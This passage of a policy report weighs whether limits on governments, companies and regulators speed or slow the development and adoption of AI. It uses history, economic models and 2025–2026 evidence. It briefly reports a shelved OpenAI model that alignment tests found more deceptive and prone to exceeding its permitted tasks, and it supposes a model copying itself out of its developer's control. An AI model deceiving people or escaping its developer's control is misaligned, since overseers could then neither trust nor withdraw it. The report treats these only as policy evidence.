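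On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check on developers, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law.

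### The government as king

A data centre, like a canal, can't be moved, and nobody can get back the money spent on training a model. If officials could block a finished model for any reason, investors would have the same worry as William Sandys, who lost his river and his £40,000. The history of river rights, the growth of telephone networks and Alvarez Barreno's finding that checks on rulers raise investment suggest that a law that lets officials block models should set out the grounds for refusal, require an early decision and let the company appeal.

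The evidence also suggests the benefit would be modest. Henisz found that limits on rulers added only a few tenths of a percentage point to the yearly growth of telephones and electricity. Fear of the government doesn't seem to be keeping investors out of AI. Anthropic had a record-breaking stock market debut in November 2026, two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

Amodei's plan gives companies little protection of this kind. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A developer that met federal requirements could still face new demands from fifty state legislatures, much as a canal builder in Provence had to satisfy every village. The benefit is that a company that won over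 the federal regulator would still be subject to state laws and lawsuits.

The Compact would bind governments differently, because each would promise the others to supervise its own companies. No parliament has authority over the G20 to enforce such a promise. The Holy Roman Emperor's ban on the ribbon loom had more legal force than the Compact is likely to have, and some German rulers ignored it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

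### Rules for companies

If overseeing AI means a government restricting companies, the closest cases are the laws on electric light, the red-flag rule and nuclear licensing. Limits on a government also affect how easily it can regulate, so they can speed or slow adoption depending on whether a technology is lawful until banned or banned until approved.

American companies can currently train a frontier model without the federal government's permission, so every veto in Congress protects them from new restrictions. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but Congress had passed no law, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. If Congress did pass Amodei's plan, the same vetoes would make it hard to repeal or correct. A 75-day waiting period, for example, might be too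 short or pointless within a year.

The motor car law of 1896 dealt with this problem by letting officials lower the speed limit without another Act. A regulator could adjust the waiting period in the same way. But an official who can quickly change these numbers to keep up with the technology can also change them to punish a company. No version of the law can fully satisfy both an investor who wants fixed rules and an engineer who knows those rules will go out of date.

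In *AI, Society, and Democracy* (2024), the economist John Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a major technology, so rules written in advance will target the wrong dangers and tend to protect established firms. He thinks governments should wait for real problems and then deal with those, and he was still arguing against early regulation in 2026. The red-flag rule supports his argument, since Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines but it also restricted petrol cars.

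Waiting for harm to appear is a good policy if the government can still act afterwards. But Parliament had promised the London water companies generous terms early on and couldn't easily take them back.

### The companies as kings

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the danger comes from the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and argues against trusting Amodei with so much power.

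A company, like a king, can rely on its reputation or accept a rule that it can't break. Anthropic's 14-day wait relies on its reputation. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may well keep its word, but a company's promises are most at risk when a competitor is about to overtake it, just as a king's were when he was short of money or losing a war.

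The wait is also short. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older models while they wait.

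Outside evaluators don't necessarily limit a company either, just as an adviser whom a king may ignore is not a veto player. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, and METR has published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Such publicity is useful, but it doesn't stop a company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's proposed law would meet this objection by giving testers the power to block a model. Burnham has said so far that the Compact would let experts check on developers, but hasn't said that they could stop one.

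Limits on companies might speed up adoption. Farmers in Provence were reluctant to depend on a canal whose owners could raise the price of water later. A hospital deciding whether to reorganise its work around one company's AI has a similar problem, and it might do so sooner if the law limited what the company could change later. This extension of the commitment argument is plausible, but none of the studies using large historical datasets tests it.

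A government that can block AI models also gains power. English kings and Ottoman sultans licensed books partly to protect themselves, and an elected government might be tempted to block a model that helped its opponents. Courts could restrain the regulator by reviewing its decisions to block models, but those reviews could cause delays like those in American nuclear power.

### Who gains from strict rules?

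David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report the argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Testing and paperwork costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earned $20 million. Sacks adds that such rules don't suit the many small, specialised models that businesses are now making for themselves.

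This is a vested-interest argument, and it has some historical support. Guild masters and the Stationers' Company used the law to keep out competitors. But most vested interests in past cases defended an old technology against a new one, whereas Anthropic leads in a new one. James Watt, who used his patent against other builders of steam engines, is a closer match for Anthropic.

Amodei's plan would exempt companies far from the frontier, so the small firms Sacks mentions would mostly avoid its costs. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks differently, arguing that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and alter. If that is right, a law must either leave some dangerous models uncovered or impose the costs Sacks complains about.

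The parts of the plan also differ in whom they would help. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. Licensed testing is more likely to protect the leaders, since a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to pay for all the required testing at once. Capture is therefore a good reason to look closely at where the law sets its threshold and who licenses the testers. But it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a rule can prevent an accident even if it enriches the people who asked for it.

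*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stops for six weeks gives up much of its lead. A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and be unwilling to accept it alone. Karpf is less charitable, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

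### When waiting is worth the cost

Daron Acemoglu, whose work with James Robinson treats the blocking of technologies mainly as a loss, has also co-written a formal case for adopting them slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back.

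Suppose a sector produces O a year with the old technology and N with the new one. In a simple version of the model, it should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year. On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then occur, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the size of the loss, which includes the old output that the sector gives up forever and the damage in excess of the new technology's output, where δ is damage per unit of output. The discount rate is ρ, and the two technologies improve at rates g₀ and g.

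Let O be 100 and N be 130, with a discount rate of 5% and no growth in the old technology. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year. Suppose also that the chance of getting stuck is 50% and the damage is 1.5 times output. The gain from switching now is 30 a year.

| Yearly growth of the new technology | Expected loss from switching now, per year | Best time to switch |
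|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | now |
| 3% | 26 | now |
| 4% | 43 | in about 2 years |
| 4.5% | 75 | in about 6½ years |

Faster growth makes waiting more attractive because a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers more damage each year as the technology's abilities grow. A short delay also gives up a smaller share of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. Waiting ends because each year without a disaster makes one less likely and the new technology keeps improving. Sectors where the possible damage is small should switch first.

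Private companies will switch to a new technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may still help.

The result depends on strong assumptions. After a disaster, the damage has to exceed the technology's benefits. If it doesn't, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper, faster growth can favour faster adoption. The technology in the model also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, whereas AI companies fund research partly with revenue from customers. The model has one government and no foreign rival. It covers the use of a technology in hospitals or schools, so it doesn't directly justify waiting to build the next AI system.

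The most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) that if people discover harms through use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Steam boilers fit it fairly well, since engineers learned from explosions that destroyed one engine house at a time. A model that could copy itself out of its developer's control would not fit, because the developer might be unable to withdraw it after discovering the harm.

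Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. A company can expand a technology but can't reverse the expansion, and it may care less than the public about the harm. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can advance in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The company can still go more slowly than the cap allows, and if it does so because it has learned of a danger, the public benefits too.

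Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, only the adjustable cap never gives the regulator reason to switch to a better policy later, so it works even if the regulator can't commit to keeping its promises. Parliament's purchase clause of 1882 was different, because the government hinted at better terms from the start, which gave investors reason to wait. Their result makes the theoretical case for a speed limit stronger than the case for a fixed tax or a permanent ban. But they assume that the regulator wants what the public wants and can enforce the cap. A regulator who serves the leading companies, or fears losing an election, might not set the cap where the public would want it.

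### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is moving much faster than the historical technologies, which took decades on average to reach a new country. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Parliament took six years to correct its mistake over electric light. An AI law that stayed too strict or too weak for six years could affect many generations of models.

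People who object to AI also differ from most opponents in the earlier cases. Harbour towns and ribbon weavers wanted to protect their incomes, so historians can reasonably count their victories as a loss for everyone else. Someone who fears an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may have no income at stake. The danger to outsiders is hard to dismiss, because Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Nuclear power is the nearest historical case, but it is only one technology.

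A handful of companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of farmers owned threshing machines. A regulator can watch a few large data centres more easily than magistrates could watch barns. But a few companies can also lobby together more easily, and one bad decision by the regulator would affect nearly the whole industry.

AI is also easier to copy than earlier technologies were. An English engineer had to travel to Hungary to build a Newcomen engine there, while a thief can send a stolen model across the world as a file. Easy copying makes any national ban on using AI less effective, but it may make a limit on building AI more effective, at least in the leading country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less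 advanced methods to steal. That would help only while America was ahead and Chinese companies depended on its work. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

Nearly all the historical studies treat adoption as a gain, which is a fair assumption for telephones and mostly for railways. Because they assume this, even solid proof that limits on rulers speed up adoption would not settle whether a country should want faster adoption of AI. A dataset that counts users would record people who use AI for attacks as adopters. In November 2026 attackers hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools.

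## Has oversight slowed or sped the deployment of AI so far?

Oversight has delayed several AI products by weeks or months. There is much less evidence that it has slowed the development of new models or changed how many people use AI. Development, release and use can proceed at different speeds. A company may train its next model while keeping a product out of one market, and a product can be on sale for a year before many people use it.

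### Rules that Europe has postponed

Critics of AI regulation often point to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but five weeks earlier the EU's governments gave final approval to a delay, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside products such as lifts and toys from August 2028.

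Nobody has had to obey the high-risk duties, so they can't have slowed anyone directly. Some firms may have held back because they expected the duties, but that effect is harder to measure.

Other parts of the Act do apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and the use of AI to read emotions at work. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules but still had to start telling customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. None of these duties looks expensive enough to keep many firms from using AI.

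The European Commission wanted technical standards and other help for businesses to be ready before the high-risk rules took effect. This is reasonable, since firms can't easily follow standards that don't exist yet. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, so the EU has only postponed the problem.

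The delay may also encourage firms to wait, because a company that prepared early spent money it could have kept by doing nothing. Investors in British electricity also waited in the 1880s after hints of better terms, though the EU corrected itself faster than the British Parliament had. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments agreed within about seven months.

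### Products that arrived late

Apple unveiled an upgraded assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 but said it would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies give rivals equal access to their platforms. Apple had proposed an intermediary through which other companies' assistants could safely reach the same features, and wanted 18 months to introduce it while Siri AI went on sale, but the European Commission refused (Apple 2026).

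A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that nothing in the law stops Apple from launching new products and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that he described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption that would leave rival assistants without an equal chance. Both accounts can be true, because Apple could have launched legally by opening the phone to its rivals at once but judged that too risky or too costly.

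Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held talks at the end of June, but the assistant still had no European launch date (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). An earlier set of Apple's AI features reached Europe in April 2025, about six months late (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

These delays may not have reduced how much AI Europeans use, since an iPhone owner in Paris who can't get Siri AI can open ChatGPT instead. The law might increase AI use in the long run if it lets better assistants compete on the iPhone, though nobody has measured this.

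Meta's Muse, an agent that can manage email and book appointments, took less time to reach the EU. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in November, and had begun to appear in EU app stores by 7 December, about 90 days after the US launch (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). Britain, which is outside the EU, also waited about two months, so EU rules probably explain only part of the gap, if any. Companies often launch in one country first to find faults or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone.

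Governments with few limits on them delay products too. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had introduced rules for such services and approved a first group of them. Baidu had to wait those five months because Chinese law required approval before a public launch, and no court or parliament was involved. The same "banned until approved" rule made vetoes so damaging to railway and river projects.

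### The model that OpenAI shelved

The clearest delay to a leading model came from a company's own rules. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its permitted tasks.

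OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a new flagship model than OpenAI had intended, and got a different model from the one it had planned to sell. OpenAI kept developing models in the meantime, so the rule affected its releases much more than its development work.

The case shows that a voluntary rule can stop a release even when competition is intense, but it is weaker evidence that such rules bind a company. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have changed its mind. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since businesses do not want an agent with access to their email to exceed its instructions. If a company released a model despite poor results, the public might never learn of those results, so the known cases probably make company rules look stricter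 than they are.

### Towns that vote against data centres

Local voters have begun to obstruct the data centres where companies train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in every case except Harwood, North Dakota.

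The measures varied widely. Ohio had 21. Conneaut and Defiance were among the towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned them altogether (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. Earlier in the year, voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres with 88% in favour, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

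*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found that opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and pollution. Like the landowners and harbour towns that fought river improvements, they bear most of the harm while most of the benefits go elsewhere. River improvers had to work along the river's course, but a data centre developer can build in any town that has enough power and is willing to take the project.

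If only one town in 41 would accept a data centre, a developer that could approach 100 suitable towns would still have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. The true share of willing towns is probably higher, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Local bans should therefore move data centres to other towns and make them more expensive before they reduce the total by much.

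Votes also tend to spare projects already under way. In April, Port Washington in Wisconsin voted about two to one to restrict future data centres, but this spared a large one already planned in the city (Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). That project is for OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ohio's voters seem receptive too. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction. The votes are too recent to have affected the supply of computing power, so they are evidence of growing resistance but not yet of slower development.

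### When a government changes the terms

The rules have already changed suddenly for two AI suppliers, which gives a small test of the argument about credible commitment. In April 2025, without a vote in Congress, the American government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits, so the new rule left it with stock it couldn't sell, and it wrote off about $4.5 billion. In August, again without a vote in Congress, the government agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

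Anthropic had a similar shock as a government supplier after it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

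An independent court thus gave Anthropic some protection that William Sandys never had when he lost his river. Neither dispute appears to have scared investors away from AI. Nvidia kept growing, and Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months after the president's order. The most likely reason is that both companies had many other customers. In terms of the canal example, expected profits were so high that AI was still worth investing in, despite a greater risk of losing some of them.

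The disputes' effect on the use of AI inside government is still unclear. An agency that builds its work around one supplier's model can lose access to it overnight if the president objects to the supplier. A cautious official might therefore delay adoption or pay for two systems. So an unconstrained executive could slow adoption among its own staff without any new law about AI.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

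Italy is one of the few places where researchers could measure how an AI ban affected the people who lost the tool. On 31 March 2023 the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

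David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. The ban seems to have disrupted the programmers' work for two days, until they found a way back to ChatGPT or a substitute.

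Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), followed more than 36,000 users and instead found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work. One explanation is that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

Two studies of the same ban by the same researchers should not differ this much if the effect were large and simple. The ban was also incomplete, since other AI coding tools stayed legal. And a chatbot from early 2023 could do much less than today's agents, so a four-week ban now might do far more damage. The episode is better evidence about enforcement, since a regulator could shut off the official service within a day but could not stop determined people from using it.

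The ban also had little lasting effect on supply. OpenAI met most of the authority's demands in four weeks by changing its website and terms, which suggests that a short, specific list of requirements need not keep a product off the market for long.

### What managers and firms report

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues tested how the prospect of regulation affects firms in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022). They asked more than a thousand American managers about their plans for AI. Some managers, chosen at random, first read about existing or proposed rules.

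People who read about rules planned to adopt less AI than people who didn't. They cared more about safety, privacy and discrimination, and they wanted to spend more on AI strategy and less on buying AI or training staff to use it. The researchers assigned the reading at random, so the reading must have caused these differences.

But the managers only read about a rule and didn't have to live under it. The text may have just reminded them that AI can go wrong, as a news story about an accident would have. They also answered before ChatGPT existed, when a firm lost less by delaying. The experiment supports the view that regulation initially makes managers cautious, but it can't show whether they would still be using less AI five years later.

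Firms across the EU face the same AI Act, but the share that use AI varies widely by country. In 2025, about 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The Act can't explain that difference. Firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often said they lacked the expertise. Many also mentioned uncertainty about the law, which the Act was supposed to reduce.

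### Fifty sets of rules

In the United States, the main dispute is over differing state laws. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by high-risk AI, then postponed it before it took effect. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. AI companies and their allies argue that differing laws will slow everyone down, and that small firms will suffer most because they can't afford lawyers in every state. Supporters of the state laws answer that states have to act because Congress hasn't.

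In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. He could not repeal them himself. Opponents can block a bill at many points in Congress, which makes it hard to pass either federal rules for AI companies or a federal ban on state AI laws.

Whether fifty state laws cost companies much more than one depends on whether the laws conflict. If a safety report cost $200,000, a company would pay $10 million if every state demanded its own version, but only $200,000 if they all accepted the strictest state's report. California's law mostly requires documents that the leading companies were already publishing, so its direct cost to them is probably small. Companies would have a much bigger problem if one state forbade something another required.

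Both sides rely mainly on predictions. Many AI companies stay in California, one of the states with the most AI laws, but this is weak evidence that the laws do little harm, because the companies, their staff and their investors were there before the laws. A better test would compare how firms on either side of a state border use AI before and after a law takes effect. This is difficult because repeated postponements mean that few of the stricter laws have been in force for long.

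### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the most complete figures on national use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product, and its September 2026 edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Singapore still lead, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI* (2026). The figures below for South Korea, the United States and Japan come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), Ireland's from Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*, and Qatar's from Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage*.

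| Country | People using AI, 2026 | Limits on the government |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% (April–June) | hereditary rulers, with a national council that only advises |
| Singapore | 64.3% (April–June) | a parliament in which one party holds 87 of 97 elected seats |
| Ireland | 48.4% (January–March) | independent parliament and courts |
| Qatar | 41.8% (January–March) | a hereditary ruler, with few formal limits |
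| South Korea | 40.6% (April–June) | independent parliament and courts |
| United States | 33.0% (April–June) | two chambers, courts and states |
| Japan | 24.7% (April–June) | independent parliament and courts |

The Emirates and Singapore, the two leaders in AI use, have weak limits on their governments. By Henisz's method, the Emirates would score 0 and Singapore about 0.12, both below Guyana's score in 1990. Their lead alone doesn't show that weaker limits speed the adoption of AI.

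The rest of the ranking doesn't support that. France and Norway, like Ireland, are close to 50%, well above Qatar. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy too and ranks 25th, four places below the United States. The largest rise between the first and second quarters was in South Korea, where parliament had overturned a president's declaration of martial law within hours in December 2024. Three Gulf monarchies with similar limits on their rulers rank from first to 25th, so other factors must matter a great deal.

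Income may explain some of the difference in AI use between countries. Average use is 28.8% in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the global North and 16.2% in the global South. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) finds that AI spreads fastest where internet connections and other digital infrastructure are strongest. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) adds that the leading countries invested early in infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. Those countries include Spain and Norway as well as the Emirates, so countries with very different governments made these investments. This fits the history of railways in Japan and Prussia, where state capacity mattered more than whether anyone could veto the ruler.

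A country's size also affects its ranking. Suppose half of a large country's people live in cities where 50% use AI, and half live in places where 20% do. The national average is 35%. A city-state whose residents use AI at the same rate as the large country's city-dwellers scores 50% and ranks far above it. Singapore has no countryside, and most people in the Emirates live in a few cities. A fair comparison would be between Singapore and London or New York.

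Microsoft bases this measure on data about the use of its own products, adjusted for internet access and the devices people have, so it is probably less reliable where people use little Microsoft software. The Emirates' figure is surprisingly high for a country with so many low-paid migrant labourers. Microsoft also has a commercial interest there, having invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in 2024. The ranking may still be right, but small differences in it don't deserve much weight.

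The figures also count users without measuring how much each one uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe may count the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranks 21st in the share of people who use them. As Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies, countries that are close on one measure of adoption can be far apart on another.

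### Facial recognition and the Chinese police

Some uses of AI strengthen rulers, and the political-loser theory predicts that these will be adopted quickly. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this prediction in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China.

They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and matched them by place and date with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs.

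It is harder to tell whether the software worked, because the police bought most of it in places that already had unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how areas responded to weather that makes protests more likely, since the police can't control the weather. This weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition than where they had bought little. This is good evidence that the technology, or something the police bought along with it, helped to suppress protest.

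The purchases also helped the companies. Firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before, including products for ordinary businesses, and they became more likely to export. One reason may be that police contracts gave them access to huge collections of images, which they could use to train better systems. Firms that won contracts may have been about to grow anyway, so 49% is probably an upper estimate of the contracts' effect.

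Under the model that Coşgel and colleagues built for printing, a ruler has no reason to limit facial recognition, because it raises both output and his hold on power. The Ottoman sultans adopted guns quickly for much the same reason. A limit on the ruler slows the adoption of such a technology, and may be intended to do so. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places and forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

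A dataset of AI adoption would show China ahead of Europe on this technology. Whether that is a success for unconstrained government depends on whether one thinks protesters should be easy to identify. The study also compares areas within China, so it doesn't show that autocracies adopt AI faster in general. For example, a Chinese official who wants cameras may still be slow to approve a chatbot that could discuss protests.

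### Does oversight make people willing to use AI?

The European Commission argues that its rules increase the adoption of AI by helping people trust it. This resembles the argument about investors and kings. Patients can't check whether a diagnostic program is safe, so they may refuse it unless someone they trust has checked it.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, found that about 70% said AI needed regulation. Many people who call for regulation already use chatbots, so getting it would not necessarily change their behavior.

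Countries where people trust AI more tend to use it more. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* puts trust at about 67% in the Emirates and 32% in the United States. The Emirates have no general AI law as strict as the EU's, so strict oversight can't be the source of that trust, but familiarity could be. The country has run AI training programmes for years, and people may come to trust a tool by using it every day without trouble.

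Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They asked 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. In both, people said they would trust the AI more, and be more willing to use it, if it carried a label showing that an independent auditor had checked it.

This gives the Commission's argument limited support, because the participants never had to use anything. A label that people notice in a survey may be easy to ignore on a crowded screen, just as most people ignore privacy notices. The label would also lose its value if a certified system failed badly. Stronger evidence would have to come from real decisions. For example, a health service could introduce the same diagnostic program in all its hospitals, choose half of them at random to have independent audits, and compare how often doctors and patients in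 the two groups accepted the program's advice.
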